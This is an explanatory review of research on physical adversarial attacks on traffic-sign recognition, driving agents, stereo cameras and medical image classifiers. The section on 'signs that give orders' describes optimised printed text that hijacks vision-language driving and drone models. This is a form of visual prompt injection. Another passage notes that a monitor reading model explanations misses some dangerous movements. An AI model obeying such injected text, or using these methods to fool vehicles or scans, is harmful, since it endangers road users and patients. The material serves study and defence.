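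They placed the printed signs among ordinary ones around a test track in Israel's Negev desert and drove past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the adversarial signs fooled the car, and those that did fooled it on almost every lap.

The 40% applies to signs that had already fooled another network from many angles, so it greatly overstates the chance that an unselected sign would work, though a real attacker could select signs the same way. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the car reported the wrong speed limit they had aimed for, and also when its sign-recognition system froze for about a minute, for reasons they could not determine. They counted it as a failure when the system did not respond to a sign, although a driver who relied on the display would have missed the real limit.

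### Four car models and thirty combinations

A test on one car is weak evidence about the rest of the market. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports the first large-scale measurement on commercial systems. A team led by Ningfei Wang at the University of California, Irvine, tested four car models from leading brands in the United States.

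They focused on hiding attacks, which aim to keep a car from noticing a real sign. They found three existing methods whose designers had shown that the effect transferred between models in the physical world, and considered these the most likely to work on a car. They then made new versions of the attacks, with two widely used object detectors as surrogates. They counted an attack as a failure if the car displayed the sign correctly as it drove past.

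The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations tested. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But in the two combinations where the attack worked, it succeeded every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that some systems from top brands are more vulnerable to transferred attacks than academic models are.

The 6.67% can't be read as the chance that a sticker would fool a randomly chosen car, because the 30 combinations shared the same few cars and attacks and so aren't independent evidence. The result was also all or nothing, so the relevant figure for the owner of an affected car is 100%. One of the three attacks had earlier succeeded against a commercial car, according to its designers, but it didn't generally work on the cars in this study.

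The university's announcement was more alarming. UC Irvine (2025) said the study demonstrated that stickers on signs "can confuse self-driving vehicles", and Ningfei Wang commented that anyone with a graphics card and a colour printer had what they needed. That equipment is roughly enough to try such an attack, but most of the attempts in the study failed.

### Why faking a sign is easier than hiding one

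Part of the gap between the cars and the academic models comes from an unexpected feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Once the system has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has finished responding to it. In one demonstration, the researchers showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it, and the system still had the sign stored 60 seconds later.

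An academic detector usually treats each video frame separately, and researchers report the share of frames in which an attack succeeds. If a car stores the signs it detects, an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the system could register the sign, because one correct detection is enough to defeat it. An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once.

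Suppose there are $n$ such moments, and the attack succeeds at moment $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The chances of success for the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If an attack has a 95% chance of hiding the sign at each of 20 moments, its chance of hiding the sign at all of them is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. An attack with a 5% chance of faking a sign at each moment has a $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. To hide the sign throughout 95% of approaches, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.7% at each moment.

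The moments in a real approach aren't independent, because a pattern that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. If all 20 moments always succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would work on 95% of approaches and the fake sign on 5%. Real cases lie between this and full independence. But if a hiding attack and a faking attack succeed at exactly the same moments, the hiding attack can never do better over a whole approach, because it has to succeed every time and the faking attack only once.

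The car's speed also matters, because Wang and colleagues divide the approach into stretches as long as the distance the car covers while memorising a sign. If a car can see a sign from 30 metres away and needs 0.15 seconds to memorise it, it has 20 chances at 36 km/h but only ten at 72 km/h. Having ten chances instead of 20 raises the hiding attack's success rate in the example from 36% to 60% and lowers the faking attack's from 64% to 40%.

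### Recalculating the published success rates

The usual measure, average success rate, doesn't show how a car's memory of signs changes the result of an attack. Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always succeeds in the second. Its average success rate is 50%, whether it hides a real sign or fakes one. If the car remembers the signs it has detected, the hiding attack never works, because the car registers the real sign during the first half. The faking attack always works, because the car registers the false sign during the second.

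Wang and colleagues applied the new measure to earlier attacks on academic models. The success rate of some hiding attacks fell from about 56% to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Hiding attacks transferred from another model had a success rate of about 13%. The 6.6% figure covers only some of the full-knowledge attacks, so the two figures don't mean that transferred attacks work better.

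The new measure also changed which methods looked good. One improvement to an attack raised its success rate by more than 20% on the old measure, but by only about 1% on the new one. One paper's hiding attack looked easier than its faking attack on the old measure, but harder on the new one.

These figures are calculations about research models, and they don't show how a commercial car would respond to a white-box attack. The attacks also weren't adapted to the memory, because their designers didn't know about it and aimed for a high average over many views. An attacker who knew about the memory would concentrate on the moment when the sign is most likely to be detected, and might do much better than 6.6%, but would still have to hide the sign throughout the approach.

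### A later test with faked signs

If memory makes faking a sign easier, attacks that fake signs should work better on commercial cars than attacks that hide them. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two commercial systems from leading brands. Two of the researchers also worked on the NDSS study, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

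Their method uses an image generator, guided by a text description and a surrogate detector, to make a picture that people should take for an advertisement or graffiti but that a sign-recognition system takes for a particular sign. The researchers drove each car past the pictures ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either ahead or to the side. One of the cars couldn't recognise stop signs, so they tested a 5 km/h speed limit sign and a children-crossing sign. After each run, they moved the car away and cleared its memory.

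The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. This is a striking result for an attack made without access to either system, but it comes from two systems, two types of sign and probably no more than a few dozen drives in good weather. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the first two limits. The tests also covered only what the display showed, not how the car would have responded.

The attack method probably mattered as well as the goal. In a computer simulation, Ma and colleagues used eight research detectors to compare their attack with an older one that alters individual pixels.

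| Attack | On its own surrogate | On the seven other detectors | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pixel-based attack | 98.6% | 0.5% to 20.4% | 17.0% |
| Image-generator attack | 82.2% | 42.0% to 100% | 82.7% |

The older attack had overfitted its surrogate, while the new one worked about as well on hidden models as on its own surrogate. Ma and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. It is probably because the generated pictures keep some of a sign's large visible features, which every detector has to learn.

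Whether these pictures are adversarial examples or just fake signs depends on whether people also see real signs in them. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the generated pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine ones. Most people therefore didn't see the sign that the detector reported, although only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life. An attacker could also put up an ordinary counterfeit sign, which needs no computing and would fool human drivers too, but a generated picture looks innocent, so it may stay up longer.

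In outdoor tests on research detectors, the false stop sign succeeded in 85.4% of cases in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues calculate that the night-time attack would still succeed every time against a system that keeps detected signs in memory, because it needs to detect the false sign only once during the approach.

### How manufacturers have responded

Wang and colleagues informed the companies whose cars they had tested and kept the brands anonymous. Their published list names five models, one of which they did not test, so that readers can't identify the vulnerable ones. This protects drivers from copycat attacks, but it also keeps them from learning whether their own car is affected.

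In 2020, the security company McAfee tricked a Tesla into speeding by putting electrical tape on a sign. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports a company's reply that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone but would also use other technologies and data, such as maps built from many drivers' reports. Fortune (2020) reported that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, said the weakness was not specific to Tesla or to Mobileye, which makes camera systems for cars.

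A map is a sensible second source of speed limits. The car could use it to reject a camera reading of 5 km/h on a motorway, and a picture tuned to fool the camera doesn't change the map. But a map helps less with new signs, such as those at roadworks, because the car then has to rely on the camera instead. The designer also has to decide which source the car should follow when the two disagree.

Filtering the camera image seems less promising. Ma and colleagues tried three defences that look for adversarial patches and remove them. The strongest still let 44% of the attacks succeed and reduced detection of genuine signs to 4%, which is too low for use in a car. Another kept 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through. The tests used research models, and a manufacturer might find a better compromise.

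### Harder targets or untuned attacks?

The 28 failures in the NDSS study could mean that commercial systems are harder to fool than academic ones. The cars' memory supports this, because a car has many chances to detect a real sign and the attacker has no way to remove a detected sign from memory. The memory also makes the comparison between 6.67% and 51.6% uneven, since the lower figure counts whole approaches by a car with a memory and the higher one comes from papers that did not account for memory. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if the cars and the academic models used equally vulnerable networks.

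The attacks may also have failed because none was tuned to the network in the car. The researchers made them on two public detectors, and the success of transferred attacks on image classifiers depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. The failure of a transferred attack is therefore weak evidence that a tuned one would fail.

Tuning an attack through queries would be difficult in practice. The display shows only a label, and attacks that use only labels need thousands of queries. Morgulis and colleagues couldn't use their television screen with the real system, because the system worked only while the car was moving. If each query required a two-minute drive past a new sign, 10,000 queries would take about two weeks of continuous driving.

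Someone who owns the car may be able to find weaknesses faster by reverse-engineering it. Morgulis and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab did this to a Tesla and found weaknesses in its perception systems. The team could set off the automatic wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car. Manufacturers shouldn't count on a network's parameters staying secret, although the study doesn't prove that an outsider could extract a complete sign-recognition network.

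Both explanations are probably partly right for attacks that hide a sign. The memory is an obstacle, but it is still unknown how well it protects against an attack designed for it. The case that commercial systems are hard targets is much weaker for attacks that fake a sign, since two of these systems accepted false signs in nearly every run, even though the attacks were not tuned to their networks. A manufacturer could settle much of the question for its own cars, because it has the parameters and knows how the memory works.

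## When a driving or robot model is fooled, does the machine act dangerously?

A car whose network has misread a scene may still drive normally. The network's output passes through several other programs before it reaches the steering or the brakes, and these programs can correct an error or make it worse. Most published attack success rates measure only the network's errors.

### From a wrong detection to a wrong movement

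A conventional self-driving system works in stages. Perception software finds the objects in each camera frame, and tracking software links these detections over time to estimate where each object is heading. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, and control software turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Detectors miss things in ordinary driving, so a tracker usually keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. Suppose a detector processes 20 frames a second, and the tracker drops a pedestrian only after 20 misses in a row. An attack lasts three seconds and makes the detector miss the pedestrian in a certain share of frames, at random:

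| Share of frames in which the detector misses the pedestrian | Chance that the tracker loses the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 95% | 89% |

An attack with a 70% success rate on the detector would have almost no effect on this car. Real misses tend to come in clusters, so a real attack with the same average would probably succeed more than 1% of the time. Commercial cars store the signs they detect, which gives similar protection, but a tracker can't keep a pedestrian in memory for as long because the pedestrian may have walked away.

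A car can avoid hitting a pedestrian if it detects them while it still has room to stop. A car at 36 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 13 metres. If an attack hides the pedestrian while the car approaches from 40 metres away to 15 metres away, it has worked for more than 60% of the approach, but the car still stops in time. At 54 km/h the car needs about 26 metres to stop, so the same attack causes a collision.

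Ningfei Wang and colleagues studied this gap in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). According to Nguyen, Lee and Husain's *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), they found that attacks could make a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were included.

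Some attacks do make a vehicle drive dangerously. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Takami Sato and others, in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could have reacted. Lane centring probably has less protection of this kind, because the software steers by its latest estimate of the lane and a small error moves the car at once.

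### Three driving agents in a simulator

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three complete driving programs, called agents, in CARLA, a simulator of urban driving. They took the agents from a public competition and left their code and settings unchanged. The test was closed-loop, meaning that each action an agent took changed what it sensed next.

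The agents differ in what their networks produce. Rails turns camera images directly into driving commands. NEAT predicts waypoints, a list of positions the car should pass through, and TCP predicts both waypoints and commands. A PID controller, a standard feedback program that corrects the gap between intended and actual movement, converts waypoints into steering and throttle. NEAT and TCP also have their route as a series of GPS points. If the waypoints lead too far from the next GPS point, a rule overrides them and the car steers towards that point instead.

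The attacker in this study knows the parameters of the network that processes the camera images but doesn't know about the controller or the rules. The attacker can place a printed patch in the scene but can't change it afterwards or interfere with the GPS. Wong and colleagues drove each agent through the chosen location several times, recorded its camera images, and used AutoAttack's step-size method to tune patches on those images. They designed one set of patches to stop the car and another to steer it out of its lane.

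| Agent | Stopping attack | Steering attack | Steering attack with the GPS rule switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | No effect on the car's path | Car left its lane |
| NEAT | Car stopped | No effect on the car's path | No effect on the car's path |
| Rails | Car stopped | Not reported | Not reported |

The stopping attack gave the same result in all three repeats on TCP. A patch of random noise didn't stop the car, and neither did a patch tuned without allowing for the simulator's lighting. The method worked on all three agents, with a separate patch for each. Wong and colleagues doubt that one patch would work on all of them, because the agents have different numbers of cameras with different resolutions.

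At first, every steering attack failed. On a straight road, the patches made TCP's network aim left into the opposing lane, but the car received no command to turn left. On a right-hand bend, they weakened the turn in the network's output, but the GPS rule restored it. When the researchers switched off that rule, the car left its lane.

NEAT kept turning correctly even without its rule, which Wong and colleagues attribute to the PID controller. They also tested replacing the network's output with a constant left turn. The rule still kept the car in its lane, but with the rule off, the controller carried out the turn. The controller therefore doesn't block every wrong command, and the patch may have disturbed NEAT's output too weakly or too briefly to affect how the car turned.

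Steering attacks need more tuning to each agent than stopping attacks do, because they have to get past the agent's rules and controller as well as its network. They also needed two larger patches instead of one. In at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, TCP's GPS rule alone makes a steering attack impossible.

The case study is small, with one location for the stopping attacks and two for the steering attacks. The researchers turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which made the attacks easier than they would be outdoors. As far as they know, nobody uses these agents in real vehicles. But because the agents ran unmodified, the study is good evidence that an attack can control a network's output and still fail to control the car.

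### Disturbances over a whole drive

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) also used CARLA in *AD²*, but tested two agents that combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. They applied three disturbances to the camera images only, none of them tuned to either agent. The first blurred the image, as sound waves can do by shaking a camera's stabiliser. The second added coloured strips, as electromagnetic interference can. The third, with a budget of 4/255 or 8/255, added faint patterns that make object detectors report things that aren't there.

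The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, a collision with another vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. All the drives took place on one busy route of 1,130 metres.

| Disturbance to the cameras | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
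| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every fourth frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every eleventh frame | 36 | 70 |
| False objects, six settings | 1.1 to 60 | 35 to 70 |
| Interference, nine settings | 0.3 to 100 | 12.6 to 100 |

Blur in every eleventh frame affects the cameras only about twice a second, but Transfuser scored 36 under it, the same score that two collisions with other vehicles would give. A low score doesn't always mean dangerous driving, though. Under the strongest continuous interference, Transfuser moved only about three metres, so it scored 0.3 without committing any offences.

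The smaller differences in the table mean little. Interfuser scored 100 under three of the interference settings, better than its score with no attack, so chance evidently strongly affects the scores. The effect of continuous blur is too large to be due to chance. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits what the network can make the car do. The controller's caution also made Interfuser so slow in normal traffic that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

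They also trained a detector that compares the views of three cameras over two successive frames. It recognised every disturbed image in a test of 4,450 samples. But they had trained it on the same three disturbances used in the test, and they acknowledge that their attackers knew nothing about the detector. The perfect score therefore applies only to static attacks, which don't adapt to the detector.

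Nguyen and colleagues moved from simulation to hardware, using two types of small research vehicle that follow a road at one to two metres per second. A network predicts a target point from a single camera's image, and a simple controller steers towards that point. Each run lasted 13 seconds, and the projected attack began five seconds in. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software, so most of their attacks altered data inside it.

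Projected gradient descent disturbed the steering and slowed the whole system, because the attack's repeated gradient calculations ran on the same small processor as the driving software. False lane lines projected onto the floor strongly changed the steering without slowing the system. These vehicles had limits on steering and acceleration, but no second type of sensor and no route to check the network's output against, so they are much easier targets than a full-size self-driving car.

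Newer driving models take written instructions as well as images. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which write a short explanation of the situation and predict a path for the car. The researchers corrupted only the text, using wrong capitals, scrambled words and stray characters that kept the meaning intact. Faulty speech recognition could also cause errors like these.

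In closed-loop simulation, the attack applied one random corruption to the text at each step, without searching for a harmful one. It counted as successful if the car strayed further from the correct path than it did with clean text, by more than a set amount and for long enough. This happened in 72% of 50 scenes with Alpamayo 1 and in 48% with Alpamayo 1.5.

Few of these successes ended in a crash. With Alpamayo 1, attacks on the car's path counted as successful in about 36 of the 50 scenes but added only three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and some corruptions made this happen less often. The number of extra collisions is a better guide to the danger than the success rate, which measures how easily the text disturbs the model.

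The written explanations were a poor guide to what the car did. In tests of single predictions, with up to 100 corruptions tried per scene, the researchers changed Alpamayo 1's explanation in 84% of scenes but worsened its path by more than a metre in only 34%. Large changes to the explanation often came with small changes to the path, and the reverse also happened. A safety monitor that reads only the explanations would therefore miss some dangerous movements.

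Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tried a simple filter that corrects spelling and formatting before the model receives the text. With the filter, the attack's success rate at changing the explanation fell from 84% to 43%. They did not test the filter against an adaptive attack.

In all three studies, disturbing the input changed how the machine moved, in some cases even though the disturbance wasn't tuned to that machine. None of these systems was known to have a rule like TCP's that replaces the network's steering, and the agent with a safety controller generally lost less performance. The studies disagree about whether harm grows steadily with attack strength. More frequent blur always made driving worse, but more frequent interference sometimes made it better, so a test at one strength could easily miss the most dangerous setting.

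### Signs that give orders

A driving system built on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can read any words in view of its camera. If it treats them as instructions, an attacker can influence it with a sign that people can read too. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tuned such signs to DriveLM, which makes driving decisions; CloudTrack, which helps a drone follow a particular vehicle; and a system that chooses a roof for a drone's emergency landing.

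The attacker can query the model and knows its standing instructions, but doesn't know its parameters. Another language model suggests short phrases and gets feedback on which ones worked. A search then chooses the wording and colours together, testing each combination on many images so that the sign's effect doesn't depend on one exact view.

Plain signs often failed. In one scene, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car, and DriveLM correctly stopped despite a sign that told it to proceed. When the researchers kept the same word and slightly changed the sign's colours, DriveLM decided to drive on. This is a single example, and the study's main comparison is with SceneTAP, an earlier method in which a language model designs a sign for one image in a single attempt. The table gives success rates with GPT-4o as the vision-language model:

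| Task | No sign | SceneTAP | Optimised sign | Optimised sign on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Driving | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for drone landing, apparently from a different version of the paper. It also reports a 92% success rate in a closed-loop simulation of the landing.

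The tuning helped most where SceneTAP did worst. The signs worked almost as well on images that the search had not used, so they had not overfitted to the search images. They had less effect on InternVL, a smaller open model. On new driving images, InternVL gave the attacker's answer 51% of the time with the sign and 33% without it, so the sign accounts for only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is easier to attack in new scenes because it reads text better.

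These attacks can work without hiding anything from the model. According to The Decoder, the model in one physical test recognised an obstacle and the risk of a collision, but concluded from the sign that it was safe to continue. Better object detection or tracking would not have prevented this error, because the model had already detected the obstacle. A separate program that brakes for any obstacle might have prevented it, but the driving test measured only the model's decisions on recorded images.

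Burbano and colleagues also printed their signs and showed them to a small robotic vehicle, and the attacks succeeded at least 87% of the time. They did not test a production car. Their results apply to systems that let a general-purpose vision-language model choose the action, and don't show how many cars on sale work this way.

### Robots that handle objects

Researchers have also tuned attacks to models that control robot arms. Teymoorianfard and colleagues cite attacks that use patches or physically interfere with sensors, and one, FreezeVLA, that makes a robot stop acting. In another attack, TRAP, an attacker who has the model's parameters uses a patch to alter the reasoning the model produces before it acts.

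These attacks are closer to the white-box attacks on image classifiers than the misleading signs are, but most of the studies measure whether the robot completes its task. A robot that drops a cup and one that strikes a person may both count as failures. Teymoorianfard and colleagues note that a small error in robotic handling is not necessarily unsafe, whereas a small error on a road can cause a crash. High success rates against robot models, or against the simulated walking agents that Andam and colleagues attacked, are therefore only weak evidence of danger to people.

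### A depth error without tuning

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses set slightly apart. Software finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them. With $d$ for this shift in pixels and $k$ for a constant that depends on the camera, the distance is

$$Z=\frac{k}{d}$$

Close objects shift more than distant ones. The software looks for the shift that makes the two images match best, but a repeating pattern matches itself in several places. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the problem as

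$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)$$

where $C$ measures how badly the two images disagree at point $x$, $s$ is the spacing of the pattern in pixels, and $n$ is any whole number. Suppose $k$ is 80 and an object is 10 metres away, so its true shift is eight pixels. If the pattern repeats every four pixels, the software may choose 12 pixels and place the object at 6.7 metres, or choose four pixels and place it at 20 metres.

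*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the way cameras sample pixels and calibrate their images can push stereo-matching software towards a wrong match, and that an attacker can use this to control the error. On one commercial stereo camera, simple repeating patterns made obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The attack needs no adversarial search or gradient. It affected conventional matching software, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo images with LiDAR.

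In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed in the CARLA simulator that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system in the vehicle behind interpreted part of the vehicle ahead as closer than it was, which was enough to trigger a response such as braking.

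Not every repeating pattern has this effect. *DepthVanish* reports that a simple repeated patch seven metres away gave a nearly correct depth estimate of 7.1 metres, so the researchers optimised the patch's structure. Both results can be true because the error depends on the pattern, the camera and the software. The later study shows that an attacker who understands how the sensor works can fool it without machine learning, but it does not show that any striped object will fool any stereo camera.

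Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that the same weakness can also cause trouble without an attacker, for instance when a fence has regularly spaced stripes. A manufacturer that tested its networks only against tuned attacks could therefore miss a fault that might appear on ordinary streets. The researchers changed the matching software so that it recognises repeating patterns and avoids the wrong match, and made related changes to the neural networks.

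### How rules and extra sensors protect the vehicle

The GPS rule in the CARLA study checks the car's heading against its route, so it can detect that a sudden left turn is wrong. It did nothing against the stopping attacks because a route doesn't show whether the road ahead is clear. Checking that requires another sensor.

An attacker who knows about a rule might also stay within its limits. If a rule takes over only when the network steers more than five degrees away from the route, an attack that keeps the car just under five degrees off course moves it a metre sideways in about 11 metres of driving, which takes just over a second at 36 km/h. Wong and colleagues did not try such an attack, but recommend that future studies consider attackers who know an agent's code and settings. Stricter limits would let the car stray less before the rule took over, but the rule would also take over more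 often in normal driving. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPS rules caused mistakes without any attack.

Extra sensors help only if the system uses them well. Transfuser and Interfuser both had undisturbed LiDAR, but continuous camera blur still ruined their driving. Both agents process camera and LiDAR data in one network, so a bad camera image can spoil the result. A separate program that brakes when the LiDAR detects an obstacle would not depend on the camera.

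But a separate check also makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of two sensors, independently, whether the aim is to hide an obstacle or to fake one. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker has a 1% chance of hiding a real one, which requires fooling both sensors, and a 19% chance of faking one, which requires fooling only one. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the chance of hiding one rises to 19% and the chance of faking one falls to 1%. An attacker might also fool both sensors at once, and Wong and colleagues cite studies of physical objects designed to do this to systems that combine cameras with LiDAR.

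Which arrangement is safer depends on what happens when the machine stops. A slow delivery robot can usually stop without harming anyone, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a drone that stops working in mid-air will fall.

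## How exposed are medical systems to tuned attacks?

To alter a medical scan, an attacker usually has to work inside the hospital or break into its systems, because the scan goes from the scanner to the hospital's image archive and then to the neural network. A road sign is easier to reach, since anyone can put a sticker on it. Once inside the hospital's systems, though, the attacker has an easier task than on a road. The scan is a file, so the attacker can set every pixel exactly, and the change doesn't have to survive printing, distance or poor light. But a hospital has more time than a car does, so a doctor may look at the image, and staff can repeat the scan if something seems wrong.

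### Who would gain from altering a scan

Carlini and colleagues doubted that attackers have much financial motive to harm self-driving cars. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues argue that medicine is different because so much money depends on diagnoses. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and by one estimate, medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some doctors and hospitals already report diagnosis codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies. Finlayson returned to the subject in *Science* in 2019.

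Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying for certain treatments. They cite a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer had a network check every skin photograph, a dishonest doctor could alter the photographs to get the diagnosis that justifies surgery. An insurer could alter mildly abnormal eye images so that fewer patients qualify for an operation. A company testing a cancer drug could alter scans to make the drug seem to work. *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* describes another motive, making a scientific result look better than it is.

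These schemes pay only if an algorithm makes or confirms the decision, which was largely a forecast in 2018. A fraudster could also more simply enter a false code or submit another patient's scan. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a substituted image. An adversarial example would pass that check because it is made from the patient's own image. This reply is convincing where insurers make such checks, but elsewhere the simpler fraud remains easier.

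### What the target and surrogate share

Finlayson and colleagues built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma, then attacked them. White-box attacks reduced the accuracy of all three from about 90% to zero. Attacks transferred from a surrogate of the same design reduced accuracy to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%, respectively. But Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* that medical studies like this one assumed the attacker could train the surrogate on the target's own data.

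Bortsova and colleagues measured how much less effective attacks are without such advantages. They used eye photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, and changed each pixel by at most about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker could not query the target. The table gives the target's AUC, the chance that it scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the network ranks every pair wrongly. "Pretrained" networks started from a public network trained on ImageNet.

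| Target and surrogate | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target not pretrained | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same design, neither pretrained | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different designs, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different designs, neither pretrained | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

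Shared pretraining on ImageNet made attacks transfer much more effectively between networks on eye photographs and X-rays, even when the networks had different designs. On lymph node images, it made transfer less effective. Pretraining also hadn't improved accuracy on those images, so the explanation may be that networks that benefit most from ImageNet keep more of what they learned from it, and therefore share more weaknesses.

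Similar training data also helped the attacker. When the surrogate and target eye networks had the same design and no pretraining, the attack reduced the AUC to 0.44 if both were trained on the same images. The AUC fell only to 0.56 if the surrogate was trained on an equally large set of images from other patients, and to 0.75 if it had half as many images. All the images came from one public collection, so a hospital's private scans would probably differ more from anything an outsider could find.

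Pretraining can help a developer with little data build a more accurate network, but it can also make the network more vulnerable to attack. Without pretraining, a network trained on 3,906 eye images had an AUC of only 0.61, and the attack barely changed it. Pretraining raised the AUC to 0.88, but the attack then cut it to 0.13.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend using fewer standard components and publishing less about a system's design, in addition to other defences. These measures should hinder an outsider who has to guess the design to build a surrogate model, but they do little against an employee who can copy the model itself. The study did not test attackers who can query the product.

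### Are transformers safer?

*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared a convolutional network, ResNet, with a vision transformer, both trained to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on microscope slides. The table shows their AUC under white-box projected gradient descent at three very small perturbation limits.

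| Network | No attack | 0.00025 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that pathology products should use transformers for their "inherent protection". Their results only partly support this. On this task, the adversarially trained ResNet did better under attack than either transformer. At a budget of 0.1, the same kind of attack changed 64% of the ordinary ResNet's answers and 61% of the ordinary transformer's, so the transformer's advantage had almost disappeared. The researchers give this result little weight because the noise is close to visible at that budget. But the doctor who judged altered images typically noticed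 the noise only at 0.13 for the transformer and 0.19 for the ResNet.

Later work makes it harder still to rely on the design. Pathology researchers now build many of their tools on foundation models, large networks trained on huge numbers of slides, whose features other programs reuse. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, attacked seven of these, all transformers, with a single noise pattern $\delta$ that they added to every image. They searched for

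$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(x)\cdot F(x+\delta)}{\|F(x)\|\,\|F(x+\delta)\|}\right]$$

where $F(x)$ is the list of features the model computes for image $x$. The fraction is 1 when the features of the original and altered images point in the same direction, and falls as they diverge. The attack therefore needs no diagnosis to aim at, and it can damage any tool that uses the features. During the search, the program also hid random parts of the pattern and disrupted the transformer's attention, to stop the pattern from overfitting one model.

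The pattern took about 13 minutes to make from 900 images. On a task with nine tissue types, it cut the accuracy of the model it was made on from 97.4% to 12.3%, about what guessing would give. It also worked on models that weren't used to make it, cutting one from 97.2% to 25.5% and another from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The pattern could change brightness by at most 20 levels. The altered images in the main test looked almost unchanged, but Wang and colleagues describe the changes in another collection as clearly visible.

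They also tried to defend the models. Blurring the images removed most of the attack's effect but also removed detail that pathologists need, and a new pattern tuned to the blur got past it. A defence that adds trained "robustness tokens" to the model raised accuracy under attack from 12.3% to only 14.4% on one model and lowered it from 48.7% to 10% on another.

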